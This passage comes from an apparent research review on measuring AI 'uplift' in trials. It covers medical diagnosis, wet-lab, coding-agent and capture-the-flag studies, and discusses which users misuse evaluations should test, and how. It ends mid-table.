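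Physicians scored 75% without AI, 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second. The gains were 9.9 percentage points (confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6), respectively. The model alone scored 87%, not significantly better than physicians using it.

Everett and colleagues attribute these gains to tailoring the model for collaboration. They point out that physicians without AI scored about the same in both trials, as did GPT-4 alone. But neither trial compared the two interfaces directly, and other differences could explain some or all of the improvement:

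- At the start of each session, a facilitator showed physicians how to paste in the whole case. Goh and colleagues' physicians got no training in prompting. The same demonstration with an ordinary chat window might have helped just as much.
- In the earlier trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.
- There was no separate control group. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who consulted the model second. They then had a chance to revise, so part of their 6.8-point gain may have come from taking a second look.

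The larger gains could also be due to chance. When the model went first, the gain was about 8 points larger than the gain Goh and colleagues found, with a rough 95% interval from 0 to 16. When it went second, the gain was about 5 points larger, with an interval from −2 to 11. The trial is good evidence that physicians can benefit from GPT-4 under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that the custom design caused the benefit.

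A structured exchange may help by giving a critique to people who might never ask for one in a plain chat window. In the second-opinion group, 14 of the 43 physicians wrote nothing to the model beyond the required input, but all 14 changed their answers after reading its analysis. Across the whole group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Years of clinical experience didn't predict scores, but we can't infer from this whether less experienced physicians gained more from the model. The model helped most with the lowest-scoring cases. This could be because it helped weaker physicians most, or because every physician has an occasional bad case.

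The order of the exchange also affected the model's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, and 3% of the time when it wasn't, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. Asking users to commit to an answer first protects them from copying the model, but can lead it to repeat their answer. This approach suits novices less well, because their first guess is more often wrong. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a related problem with ChatGPT Health. In borderline cases, the odds that its advice on urgency would change were 11.7 times higher if the user mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

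### Images, voice and video in the laboratory

Laboratory novices can send a chat model photos of things they don't know how to describe. Live video could let the model detect mistakes that the user wouldn't think to mention, and spoken instructions let people keep both hands on their work.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues expected these features to help. Their study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. It randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. Over three days, participants had to insert a ring of DNA into harmless *E. coli* bacteria, grow the bacteria, make them produce proinsulin (the precursor of insulin), and prepare a sample so that a mass spectrometer could confirm the proinsulin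 was there.

| Outcome | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Groups of five are far too small to estimate uplift, because each person changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points. The gap on the first attempt was 40 points, with a rough 95% interval from −16 to 73, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The result could reach conventional statistical significance only if the groups differed by at least four successes.

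Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt. This help probably raised success in both groups, and some of the ChatGPT users were relying partly on the experts' prompting skill. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study lacked statistical power and argue that small studies should aim to describe how people use AI.

In the final version of the study, participants typed their questions and read the replies. Some complained that sifting through o1's detailed answers slowed down the experiment. The researchers had earlier tested a version of ChatGPT with video and voice on volunteers, who found it distracting and mostly fell back on written instructions. Some disliked the voice or felt that the model interrupted with questions too often, and others struggled to point the camera at their work. The model also repeatedly told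 people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

Romero-Severson and colleagues still believe that vision, video and voice "will likely be essential" to an AI lab assistant for low-skill users. They offer little argument beyond saying that such an assistant would be the most useful kind of AI in many scenarios involving these users. They started out thinking that untrained people might respond better to video and audio instructions than to text, but the volunteers did the opposite of what they expected. They blame some of the trouble on an interface less polished than public products. Their belief in these features is plausible, but their observations don't directly support it. The switch to text also came with a switch to a reasoning model, so the researchers can't tell which change solved the problem with the equipment. A test of the camera's value would give everyone the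 same model and randomly assign who can use the camera.

People may not use a feature even when it is available, as Hong and colleagues found with image uploads. An interface could ask for a photograph whenever a user reports a problem, so users wouldn't need to know beforehand that the feature exists.

### How the window presents answers

Layout affects how much people believe what they read. In an example from *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), people consistently rated a structured visual page as more trustworthy than a plain chat reply with similar content. The extra trust helps users stick with a correct answer, but the same layout would also make a wrong answer more convincing, so it increases reliance without improving users' judgement.

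A chat window can also be easier to use than a more complex display. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared an LLM-based chatbot with a graphical dashboard on industrial tasks. People with low data literacy were 12.4 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot (confidence interval 3.5 to 21.6), while those with higher data literacy showed no reliable difference. The study's planned comparison between the two groups did not confirm that the less skilled group gained more, although these results suggest it. The chatbot's advantage disappeared on the hardest task, where accuracy was 47.0% with the chatbot and 50.2% with the dashboard.

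Showing how confident the model is could help users judge its answers, but only if they have a better way to answer the questions it is unsure about. Suppose a model marks 70% of its answers as confident and the rest as unsure, and 75% of the confident answers and 25% of the unsure ones are right. A user who copied everything would score 60%. A user who can solve half the problems alone would score 67.5% by keeping the confident answers and working out the others. A novice who can solve only 5% alone would score 54% by the same method, so they would do better to copy even the unsure answers. The warning would help them only if it led them to a better source.

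Comparing answers from several models can alert users to possible mistakes. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) suggested that participants may do better with several models because they can use one to check another's work. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, with four equally tempting wrong answers per question. They would agree on 40% of questions, and 90% of those shared answers would be right. On the other 60%, the user would still have to decide which model to believe, if either. Real models share some mistakes, which makes agreement less informative. If the two models made all the same mistakes, they would always agree but still be right only 60% of the time.

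### Friction in a study's own interface

Researchers often build their own chat window to log conversations or control which models people use. If the window is slow, confusing or missing features, participants may ask fewer questions than they would with a commercial product. Control participants use an ordinary web browser, so these problems lower only the treatment group's success and make uplift look smaller.

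The formula from the section on refusals shows how much an awkward interface can reduce uplift. The unskilled user in that example gained 21.6 points when the model refused nothing. If an awkward interface lowers their chance of getting through the asking step by a fifth, from 60% to 48%, their uplift falls to 17.3 points. A 20% refusal rate would cause the same loss, but someone using the model outside the study wouldn't have the loss caused by the interface.

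Features meant to help can also add friction. The camera and voice features did so at Los Alamos, and in about 10% of second-opinion cases Everett and colleagues' customised model failed to show the comparison it was supposed to produce. In a timed trial, even small delays can leave participants with less time for the task.

Researchers can't easily measure friction by randomly assigning people to the custom window or a commercial one, because detecting the loss in this example would take about 3,500 people. It is easier to watch a few people use the interface before the trial and fix whatever stops them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing custom interfaces rigorously before using them in a study. They also recommend reporting which tools participants had, so that readers can judge how closely the setup resembles a product people actually use.

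## What changes when the model acts instead of only answering

In an agentic interface, the user sets a goal and the model plans and takes actions to reach it, such as searching, editing files and running programs. The agent does some of what a skilled prompter would do, which could help unskilled users most. But it produces longer pieces of work that someone has to specify and check, which could favour people who already know the subject. In two small experiments, people got more programming work right with agents than with less autonomous tools. The evidence on whether agents narrow or widen the gap between skilled and unskilled users is much weaker.

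### One task in two interfaces

Suppose someone has 200 files of temperature readings and wants a chart of monthly averages. With a chat interface, they describe the files and the model writes a program. They copy the program to their computer and run it, but it stops because a software package is missing. They paste the error into the chat, install the package the model names, and try again. Now the program fails on a file with an extra column, which they hadn't mentioned because they didn't know about it. After several more rounds, they have a chart.

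With an agentic interface, they make the same request and give the agent permission to read the folder and run programs. The agent opens some of the files, finds the extra column, writes the program, installs the package, and corrects errors until it has a chart.

| Step | Chat interface | Agentic interface |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | User | User |
| Splitting the task into parts | User, or the model if asked | Agent |
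| Giving context | User | Agent reads the files, user adds what they don't contain |
| Granting access to files and tools | User pastes in material | User sets permissions |
| Running the code | User | Agent |
| Reading errors | User copies them, model interprets them | Agent |
| Retrying | User asks again | Agent |
| Deciding that it is done | User | Agent stops, user accepts or rejects the result |

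The agent takes over most of the follow-up and some of the work of supplying context. The user still has to state the goal, grant access and check the result. If some files contain dates such as 03/04, the agent could read that as 3 April or 4 March, and the program would run without an error either way. A user who knows where the sensors were could specify the format, or notice that one winter month looks too warm. A user who doesn't check would get a wrong chart from either interface, and with the agent they might never see the line of code that caused it.

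Agents also can't use knowledge that nobody has written down. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues observed 19 developers working with an agent. Some delegated the whole task, and others split it up with the agent's help. The main barrier to using the agent effectively was its lack of the developers' tacit knowledge.

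In a laboratory, an agent could take over the steps done on a computer, but a person would still have to do the physical steps, such as pipetting. The agent could run software to check a DNA sequence, for example, which might have helped Hong and colleagues' participants with the molecular cloning they struggled with.

### Two predictions about the skill gap

Agents should narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users if they do the prompting themselves, but widen it if specifying and checking long work is harder than managing a chat. The formula from the section on refusals, uplift = asking × answering × judging × acting × (1 − *b*), shows what each outcome might look like. The table starts with the same two users and no refusals. Every agent raises the chance of getting through the acting step from 80% to 100%. This change and all the others are invented.

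| Interface | Unskilled user's uplift | Skilled user's uplift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 21.6 points | 58.3 points | 36.7 points |
| Agent that only carries out the work | 27.0 points | 72.9 points | 45.9 points |
| Agent that also finds context and tests its work | 61.2 points | 72.9 points | 11.7 points |
| Agent whose work is harder to check | 16.2 points | 64.8 points | 48.6 points |

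In the third row, the unskilled user's chance of success rises from 60% to 85% for asking and from 50% to 80% for judging. The skilled user needs that help less, so their rates stay at 90%. In the last row, the success rate for judging falls to 30% for the unskilled user and 80% for the skilled one, and the unskilled user then gains less from the agent than from the chat window.

In the second row, the agent increases both users' uplift by the same proportion, so the skilled user's uplift is still 2.7 times the unskilled user's, as it was with chat. The gap between them still grows by 9 percentage points. A wider gap in points therefore doesn't show that agents suit skilled people better, and studies should report both the gap and the ratio.

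If agents narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users, unskilled users should gain more from switching to an agent, and skill should predict success less strongly afterwards. If agents widen the gap, the reverse should hold. Agents may narrow it on short tasks where mistakes stop the program from running, and widen it on long tasks where a wrong result looks like a right one.

To test this, researchers could recruit equal numbers of skilled and unskilled people and randomly assign each person to a chat interface or an agent running the same model. At the rates above, they would need about 390 people to detect the narrowing in the third row and about 3,000 to detect the widening in the second. Experiments so far have been much smaller.

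### Students trying an agent for the first time

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first controlled study of how developers work with coding agents. In April and May 2025, 20 students used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions in a chat panel, and OpenHands, an agent that can edit files and run programs. All of them already used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used a coding agent before. Each student had 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, and did the same type of task with both: analysing data from the web, adding a feature to existing software, or fixing a bug.

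| Outcome | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's time on correct solutions | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The 35-point difference in correct solutions is statistically significant (P = 0.02), but a rough 95% interval runs from 6 to 64 points. The time figures cover only correct solutions, so if each student did one task per tool, they come from about five people with Copilot and twelve with OpenHands. OpenHands halved the time users spent only if waiting for it is excluded, which helps people who can do other work while they wait but not those working on a single urgent task.

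The recordings fit the division of labour described above. Most participants pasted the researchers' task description into both tools. With Copilot, they also had to set up the software and run the code themselves, and one said the set-up took around eight minutes. With OpenHands, they rarely mentioned set-up and mainly oversaw the agent while it debugged.

Some of the benefit may have come from other differences between the tools. Participants used OpenHands through a ready-made web application but ran Copilot on their own computers. OpenHands always used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Copilot users could choose between that model and several others. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

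Chen and colleagues picked tasks that existing agents hadn't solved, yet participants solved 60% of them with an agent. This suggests that the users contributed something, though the earlier agents may have run on other models. Most participants rated their Python skills as intermediate or better, so the study can't show whether weaker programmers gained more. Still, the results show that people can benefit from an agent without having used one before.

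### The same model in both interfaces

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *(Im)Paired Programming*, because both of their interfaces used GPT-4.1. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot. The agent edited the students' code directly. The chatbot couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write most of the program themselves.

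Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Among students using the chatbot, those who had scored higher on a web programming quiz did better. This was not true among students using the agent, nearly all of whom did well. The narrowing hypothesis predicts this pattern.

However, Balepur and colleagues base the contrast on one relationship being statistically significant and the other not, which is weaker evidence than a significant interaction term. Skill also had little room to matter if almost everyone with the agent scored highly, and a harder task might have spread out their scores. The chatbot was also much more limited than a commercial one, which could have written the whole game. That would probably have helped the weaker programmers most and left a smaller gap for the agent to close.

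After the task, students answered questions about their own code. Agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than chatbot users. Stronger programmers scored higher in both groups, so the agent did not close the gap in understanding between them and weaker programmers. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features using only the limited chatbot. Agent users started with better code but understood it less well, and they ended up with about the same accuracy as chatbot users.

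Lower comprehension should make mistakes harder to find, although the study didn't test this directly. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time understood their code better than those who let changes through automatically, but they tended to be stronger programmers to begin with.

In both this study and Chen and colleagues', the researchers wrote out what the finished program should do, and participants could paste it in. Copied requirements made up 79% of the prompts that Balepur and colleagues' students sent to the agent. Outside a study, users have to work out the requirements themselves, and less skilled people may leave some out. The experiments may therefore overstate how much agents narrow the gap between more and less skilled users.

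Thorgeirsson (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, found that skill still matters when the AI writes all the code. In a preregistered study of 100 students, those who wrote better or had learned more computer science got better results. The link with computer science held after controlling for general cognitive skills. But the study had no comparison with a chat interface, where the same skills might have mattered even more.

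### Experienced developers on their own code

The studies above compared two AI tools, whereas a trial by the research organisation METR measured uplift directly by comparing work with and without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with both a chat panel and an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

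Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

Checking and repairing the output explains part of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters reported reading every line of AI-written code, and on tasks with usable screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up output. They also said the models lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects. The slowdown tended to be greater on tasks they already knew well, which is further evidence that subject knowledge can reduce uplift.

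Becker and colleagues found little support for the idea that the developers slowed down because they lacked skill with the tools, though only 44% had used Cursor before. Developers with prior Cursor experience slowed down about as much as those without it, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. In the first 50 hours of use, more experience didn't clearly reduce the slowdown.

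The trial's evidence that long practice with agents helps comes from one developer, who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours and seemed to get a speedup of roughly 25%. A second developer later reported having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial, correcting an earlier answer. That developer was slower with AI, and including them in the most experienced group lowers the group's estimated speedup to about zero.

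The trial can't rule out a benefit from practice either, because it had 246 tasks but only 16 developers, and experience differs mainly between developers. Becker and colleagues also point out that people who use AI a lot may get worse at working without it. Their uplift would then grow even if their results with AI stayed the same.

The trial provides even less evidence about the interface. Developers chose when to use Cursor's agent and its chat. They used the agent on 55% of AI-allowed tasks and the chat on 48%, so the result is an average over both.

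### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, when many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
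| Second experiment, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, newly recruited (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but considers the new data very weak evidence of how much. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to work without AI.

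These choices probably removed the people and tasks with the most to gain, so the true speedup is likely larger than the estimates. They could also hide a skill gap. Suppose skilled agent users save 60% of their time on half of their tasks and 10% on the rest, while less skilled users save 10% on everything. If the skilled users withhold all the tasks on which they save 60%, both groups will appear to save 10%. METR says that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the real distortion should be smaller than in this example, but the most active adopters are still the most likely to be missing from its data.

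Time is also harder to measure with agents. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and struggled to say how long each task took. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agent either halved the time or saved none, depending on how time was counted.

Agents may have caused the returning developers' change from slower to faster, but the experiment can't separate this explanation from others. The models had also improved, the developers had had more time to practise, and only ten of the original 16 came back. To isolate the effect of the interface, METR would have needed to give some developers the new models only in a chat window.

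The returning developers also appeared to gain more than the new recruits, which could suggest that practice helps. The difference could easily be chance, but the new recruits tended to work on smaller, less mature projects, where we would expect AI to help more, based on the first trial.

### Skill among people who already use agents

Usage data cover far more people than these experiments. But *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that earlier productivity research studied code-completion and conversational tools, and that none of it separated agentic from conversational use in observational data.

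A study of Cursor's code editor by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago comes close to comparing a model that acts with one that only answers. According to Cursor, junior developers were more likely to accept short code completions, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that an extra 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate for agent code, after controlling for role, sector and seniority.

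The widening hypothesis would predict this reversal if acceptance meant success. Experienced developers may give better instructions, and LeadDev reports that they more often asked the agent to plan or explain. But they may also have given it easier work, or been quicker to see that its code was fine. Acceptance rates also don't show whether junior developers who accept less are rejecting good code or bad code.

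Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. An anonymous guide, *Who the Agent Rewards*, gives verified success rates of 15% for novices and 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. If those figures are right, success with agents still differs widely by expertise. They don't show that agents widened the gap, because the same people might have differed as much in a chat window. The groups probably also brought different tasks, and experts who ask for tests could have more of their successes verified.

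Experience also changes how people supervise agents. The Decoder reports that in another Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted it more. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving every step, but this doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

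New features could create new differences in skill. On one day in June 2026, 81% of Cursor's "power users" used subagents (additional agents that handle part of a task), compared with 15% of users in the middle band. But Cursor's *Insights Lab* defines these groups by how many tokens they use with the agent, and subagents also use tokens, so part of the gap comes from the definition.

The work of checking may also fall on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted into May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. These figures aren't from a randomised trial, but they suggest that measuring only how quickly the user finishes could overstate what agents contribute.

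### A hacking competition with and without humans

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared human teams with agents working alone in a 24-hour university contest. The contest had 17 new challenges, in which players look for hidden text by exploiting deliberately insecure systems. Forty-one of the 95 competitors joined the study and could use a chat assistant with three Claude models. The researchers also ran four agents on the same challenges, each with the same three models.

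The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, enough for second place among the human teams. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting and missing context held people back more than the models did. The chat logs give this some support, showing that players did by hand what an agent does automatically. Players often pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. When it suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions.

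Prompting is only one of several possible reasons for the agents' lead. The best agent was the highest scorer of 12 combinations, and each combination had up to three attempts at every challenge. The agents could also install tools and run commands directly. No group of players directed the agents, so the contest doesn't measure how much an agent would have helped a novice.

Players with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. But Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges players said they had previously solved with AI, so the measure partly reflects skill at such challenges. They also report that 64% of players with little security knowledge but high AI expertise reached intermediate or high scores. That figure may be unreliable, because group sizes elsewhere in the paper imply that only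 three players were in this group, and no share of three players comes to 64%.

In the contest, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the older and smaller Haiku 3.5 cut the best agent's score from 4,900 to 1,100. Agents that could use tools flexibly did much better than more restricted ones when the model was strong, but that advantage largely disappeared with the weak model. If a trial introduces a new agent and a new model together, we can't attribute the whole improvement to either one.

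### Cases of unskilled people using agents

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent on practice challenges. The student tried many strategies and spent little time on each. The study helps show how a novice works with an agent, but it had only one participant and no comparison, so it can't show how well the student would have done with a chatbot or a textbook.

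Reports from AI developers and governments about low-skilled offenders using coding agents are case evidence. They can establish that someone committed an offense using an agent, and sometimes what the agent did. They rarely show how many similar people tried and failed, or whether the offender could have succeeded by copying code from a chat window. If ten offenders would have succeeded without an agent and twelve succeed with one, investigators may find the agent's logs in all twelve cases, although it made the difference in only two.

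## Which user an uplift estimate should stand for

A trial measures an AI model's uplift only for the people it recruited and the setup it gave them, and different people or a different setup could have produced a different number. Statisticians call the exact quantity a trial is designed to estimate its *estimand*. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a complete estimand names the population, the treatment, the comparison, the outcome and any other variables the estimate depends on. Researchers should settle all of these before collecting data so that they can't switch afterwards to whichever population or comparison gives the more striking result.

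### One trial, several quantities

The same guidelines offer a template for stating a result without overreaching. The cell culture result from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial by Hong and colleagues, would read roughly like this: among adults near Boston with almost no laboratory experience and four hours of LLM training, access to leading mid-2025 models without safety classifiers changed the success rate by an estimated 13.6 percentage points (confidence interval −1.8 to 28.1) over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. Applying the result to other users, models or tasks would need more evidence.

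That figure counts everyone in the treatment arm, including people who dropped out or barely used the models. It measures the effect of *offering* people AI, known as the intent-to-treat effect. The effect on people who actually use it can be larger. If 80% of participants use the model and access makes no difference to the rest, an overall effect of 13.6 points means an effect of 17 points among users. Someone planning an attack with a model's help would presumably use it, so the effect among users is more relevant to a misuse assessment.

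It still doesn't isolate skilled use, because researchers have to decide what counts as using the model. Hong and colleagues counted participants as engaged if they used their assigned resources at least once. The guidelines give a stricter example, using the tool for more than 80% of tasks, but someone could meet either standard with bad prompts.

The uplift estimate also depends on how persistent users are. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with LLMs succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a gap of 17 points. This gap may better reflect the uplift for a determined user, but different kinds of people may have dropped out of each arm, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

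The choice of comparison can matter even more. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task with only the internet, 35% with last year's model and 40% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 20 points over the internet, but only 5 points over last year's model. A developer deciding whether to release the new model might reasonably use the smaller number. But four releases in a row that each add 5 points would add 20 in total, and a trial that compares each model only with the one before it would not measure that total.

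### Weighing numbers of people against size of gain

Which users matter most for misuse depends on how many would try to cause harm and how much a model helps each one. A group's expected number of extra successful attempts is the number of people who try multiplied by the group's uplift. All the numbers below are invented.

| Group | People who try | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Uplift | Extra successes |
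|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.0 | 0.3 points | 3 |
| People with some training | 50 | 5% | 15% | 3.0 | 10 points | 5 |
| Experts | 2 | 50% | 62% | 1.24 | 12 points | 0.24 |

Novices have the largest ratio, experts gain the most percentage points, and people with some training account for the most extra successes. A trial in only one of these groups would miss something important about the others. The table also counts every success as equally harmful, although an expert might be able to do much more damage.

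*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it as the main measure of harmful uplift. If nobody can do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model needs the highest level of scrutiny. The ratio is easy to understand, but it is unstable for novices, who rarely succeed at hard tasks. Suppose a model has no effect, and only one person succeeds across two groups of equal size, one with the model and one without. There is a 50% chance that this person is in the group with the model, which would make the measured ratio infinite.

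### The case for typical novices

Most people who might misuse a model are probably novices, because most people are novices. If biologists and non-biologists are equally unlikely to want to cause mass harm, a country with 1,000 times as many non-biologists as biologists also has 1,000 times as many non-biologists as biologists who want to cause it. Some experts could already do harm without AI, but a model that makes novices capable adds a new and much larger group of potential attackers. Novices are also easier to study, because researchers can define them by a single limit on laboratory experience.

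Novices who join a paid study may be very different from novices who would spend a year on an attack. In the appendix to STREAM, their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues note that threat models often involve highly motivated, persistent people, and they recommend using pay and bonuses to create similar motivation. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol, but they also barred participants from studying the tasks at home, posting questions online or emailing anyone for help. A real attacker wouldn't follow those rules. Lifting them could help people in both arms, so it isn't clear whether uplift would rise or fall.

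Researchers can answer much of this objection while still studying novices by recruiting people who are new to biology but persistent and experienced with AI. Several practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed suggested recording participants' education, scientific background, AI experience and relevant cognitive or behavioural traits. This would show how closely a sample resembles the people of concern.

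The average success rate among ordinary novices also limits how many of them could have succeeded because of a model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 5.2% of participants with LLMs completed all three core tasks, so at most 5.2% could have done so because of the models. Allowing for chance, the limit could be as high as about 13%, and it applies only to people with similar skills and motivation. But even 1% of a large population could be a lot of people.

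### The case for trained users with safeguards off

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it could help a capable attacker, including one who gets past the safeguards. After the release, users will get better at using it, jailbreaks may spread, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Testing trained participants on a model without safeguards accounts for some of these changes in advance. If those participants gain little, less prepared users will probably gain little too. The reverse doesn't hold, since untrained people may gain nothing from a model that would greatly help a skilled user.

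Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants in studies meant to test maximal capability should get AI training, already be familiar with the tools, or both.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which also covers studies of AI's benefits, instead recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims. Combined with the conventional 80% chance of detection, the stricter level requires about as many participants as Vaccaro and colleagues' approach, roughly 1.7 times as many as a conventional trial. But it would miss one in five effects of the target size,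 while their approach would miss one in 20, so theirs is better for decisions that depend on ruling out danger.

However, no trial can establish a true upper bound. Hong and colleagues trained their participants and ran the models without classifiers, but still write that their results "may not be appropriate" as an estimate of worst-case risk. They expect novices to get better at eliciting help as people become more familiar with LLMs and interfaces improve, and they note that newer, more specialised biology tools make fewer errors. They also say their study may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. Training also doesn't necessarily produce the highest score, as the BCG consultants on the brand task showed.

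A test designed around an unusually capable user can also exaggerate the danger. If almost no attackers have that much training and access, a developer who acts on the result may restrict a model that would have helped many legitimate researchers.

These trials are best treated as a demanding test in which a small estimate is more conclusive than a large one. A small estimate with a narrow confidence interval is reassuring about everyone less capable than the participants. A large estimate is a reason to run another trial with the safeguards on and more typical users, but it isn't enough to show that the released model would be dangerous. A wide interval around zero gives no reassurance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out an uplift above a preset limit.

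### The case for experts

Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may be able to use a model's new abilities long before novices can. If so, evaluators who wait for novices to show uplift will learn late that the model can help experts. Experts have also been behind some past attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

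But experts often have less to gain, like the experienced developers who got slower with AI in METR's first trial. Experts are also scarce and vary widely in skill, so a small trial might, by chance, put most of its best virologists in one arm.

An expert in one part of a project may be a beginner in another. A virologist who has never assembled DNA fragments could gain a lot from help with that step, and would know enough to use good advice and to notice mistakes better than a complete novice would.

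Having each expert do one task with a model and a matched task without it, in random order, would also reduce the problem of differences between experts. If scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.7, testing 15 experts this way gives as precise an estimate as dividing 100 between two groups. The main weakness is that experts who use the model first can apply techniques they learned from it to the second task, which would make uplift look smaller.

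In biosecurity, it is still unclear whether experts gain first. Zhang and colleagues gave their experts only internet access, so they couldn't compare experts' uplift with novices'. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that biology experience changed uplift in cell culture (P = 0.27), but everyone in their trial was a novice, and the test was weak.

A developer who can run only one trial before a release should probably choose people with some biology training and plenty of AI practice, and give them the model without safeguards. They can act on good answers but still have gaps in their knowledge that a model could fill, so a precise finding of little uplift among them would be unusually informative. But it wouldn't show how many novices the model might help, or what it could do for a specialist working on something new.

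### What the EU Code and STREAM ask for

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, ties the choice of user to the risk scenario. It asks developers who sign it to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misuse actors realistically could, and to match the context in which people are expected to use the model. A trial with people who have hardly used a chatbot might be adequate if the scenario involves an impulsive lone novice, but it would fall short if the scenario involves a well-organised group. So the developer has to say how skilled the actor is before anyone can judge whether the test was strong enough.

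The main STREAM standard, published in August 2025, covers benchmark tests. Its appendix adds preliminary guidance on uplift trials, based on interviews with several practitioners who had run them. Many said that participants often "underuse" AI compared with what researchers expect. Some had also seen overreliance, such as participants who used the model and forgot that they could also search the internet. McCaslin and colleagues don't give a count for either observation, so both are best read as experienced opinion.

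A participant who relies too heavily on AI can also make uplift look too small. If the internet has a better answer than the model, control participants may find it while treatment participants don't search for it, whereas a skilled attacker would use both the model and the internet.

McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to report five things about participants' AI skill and setup. Hong and colleagues' paper is an example of such reporting.

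| What STREAM asks for | What Hong and colleagues report |
|---|---|
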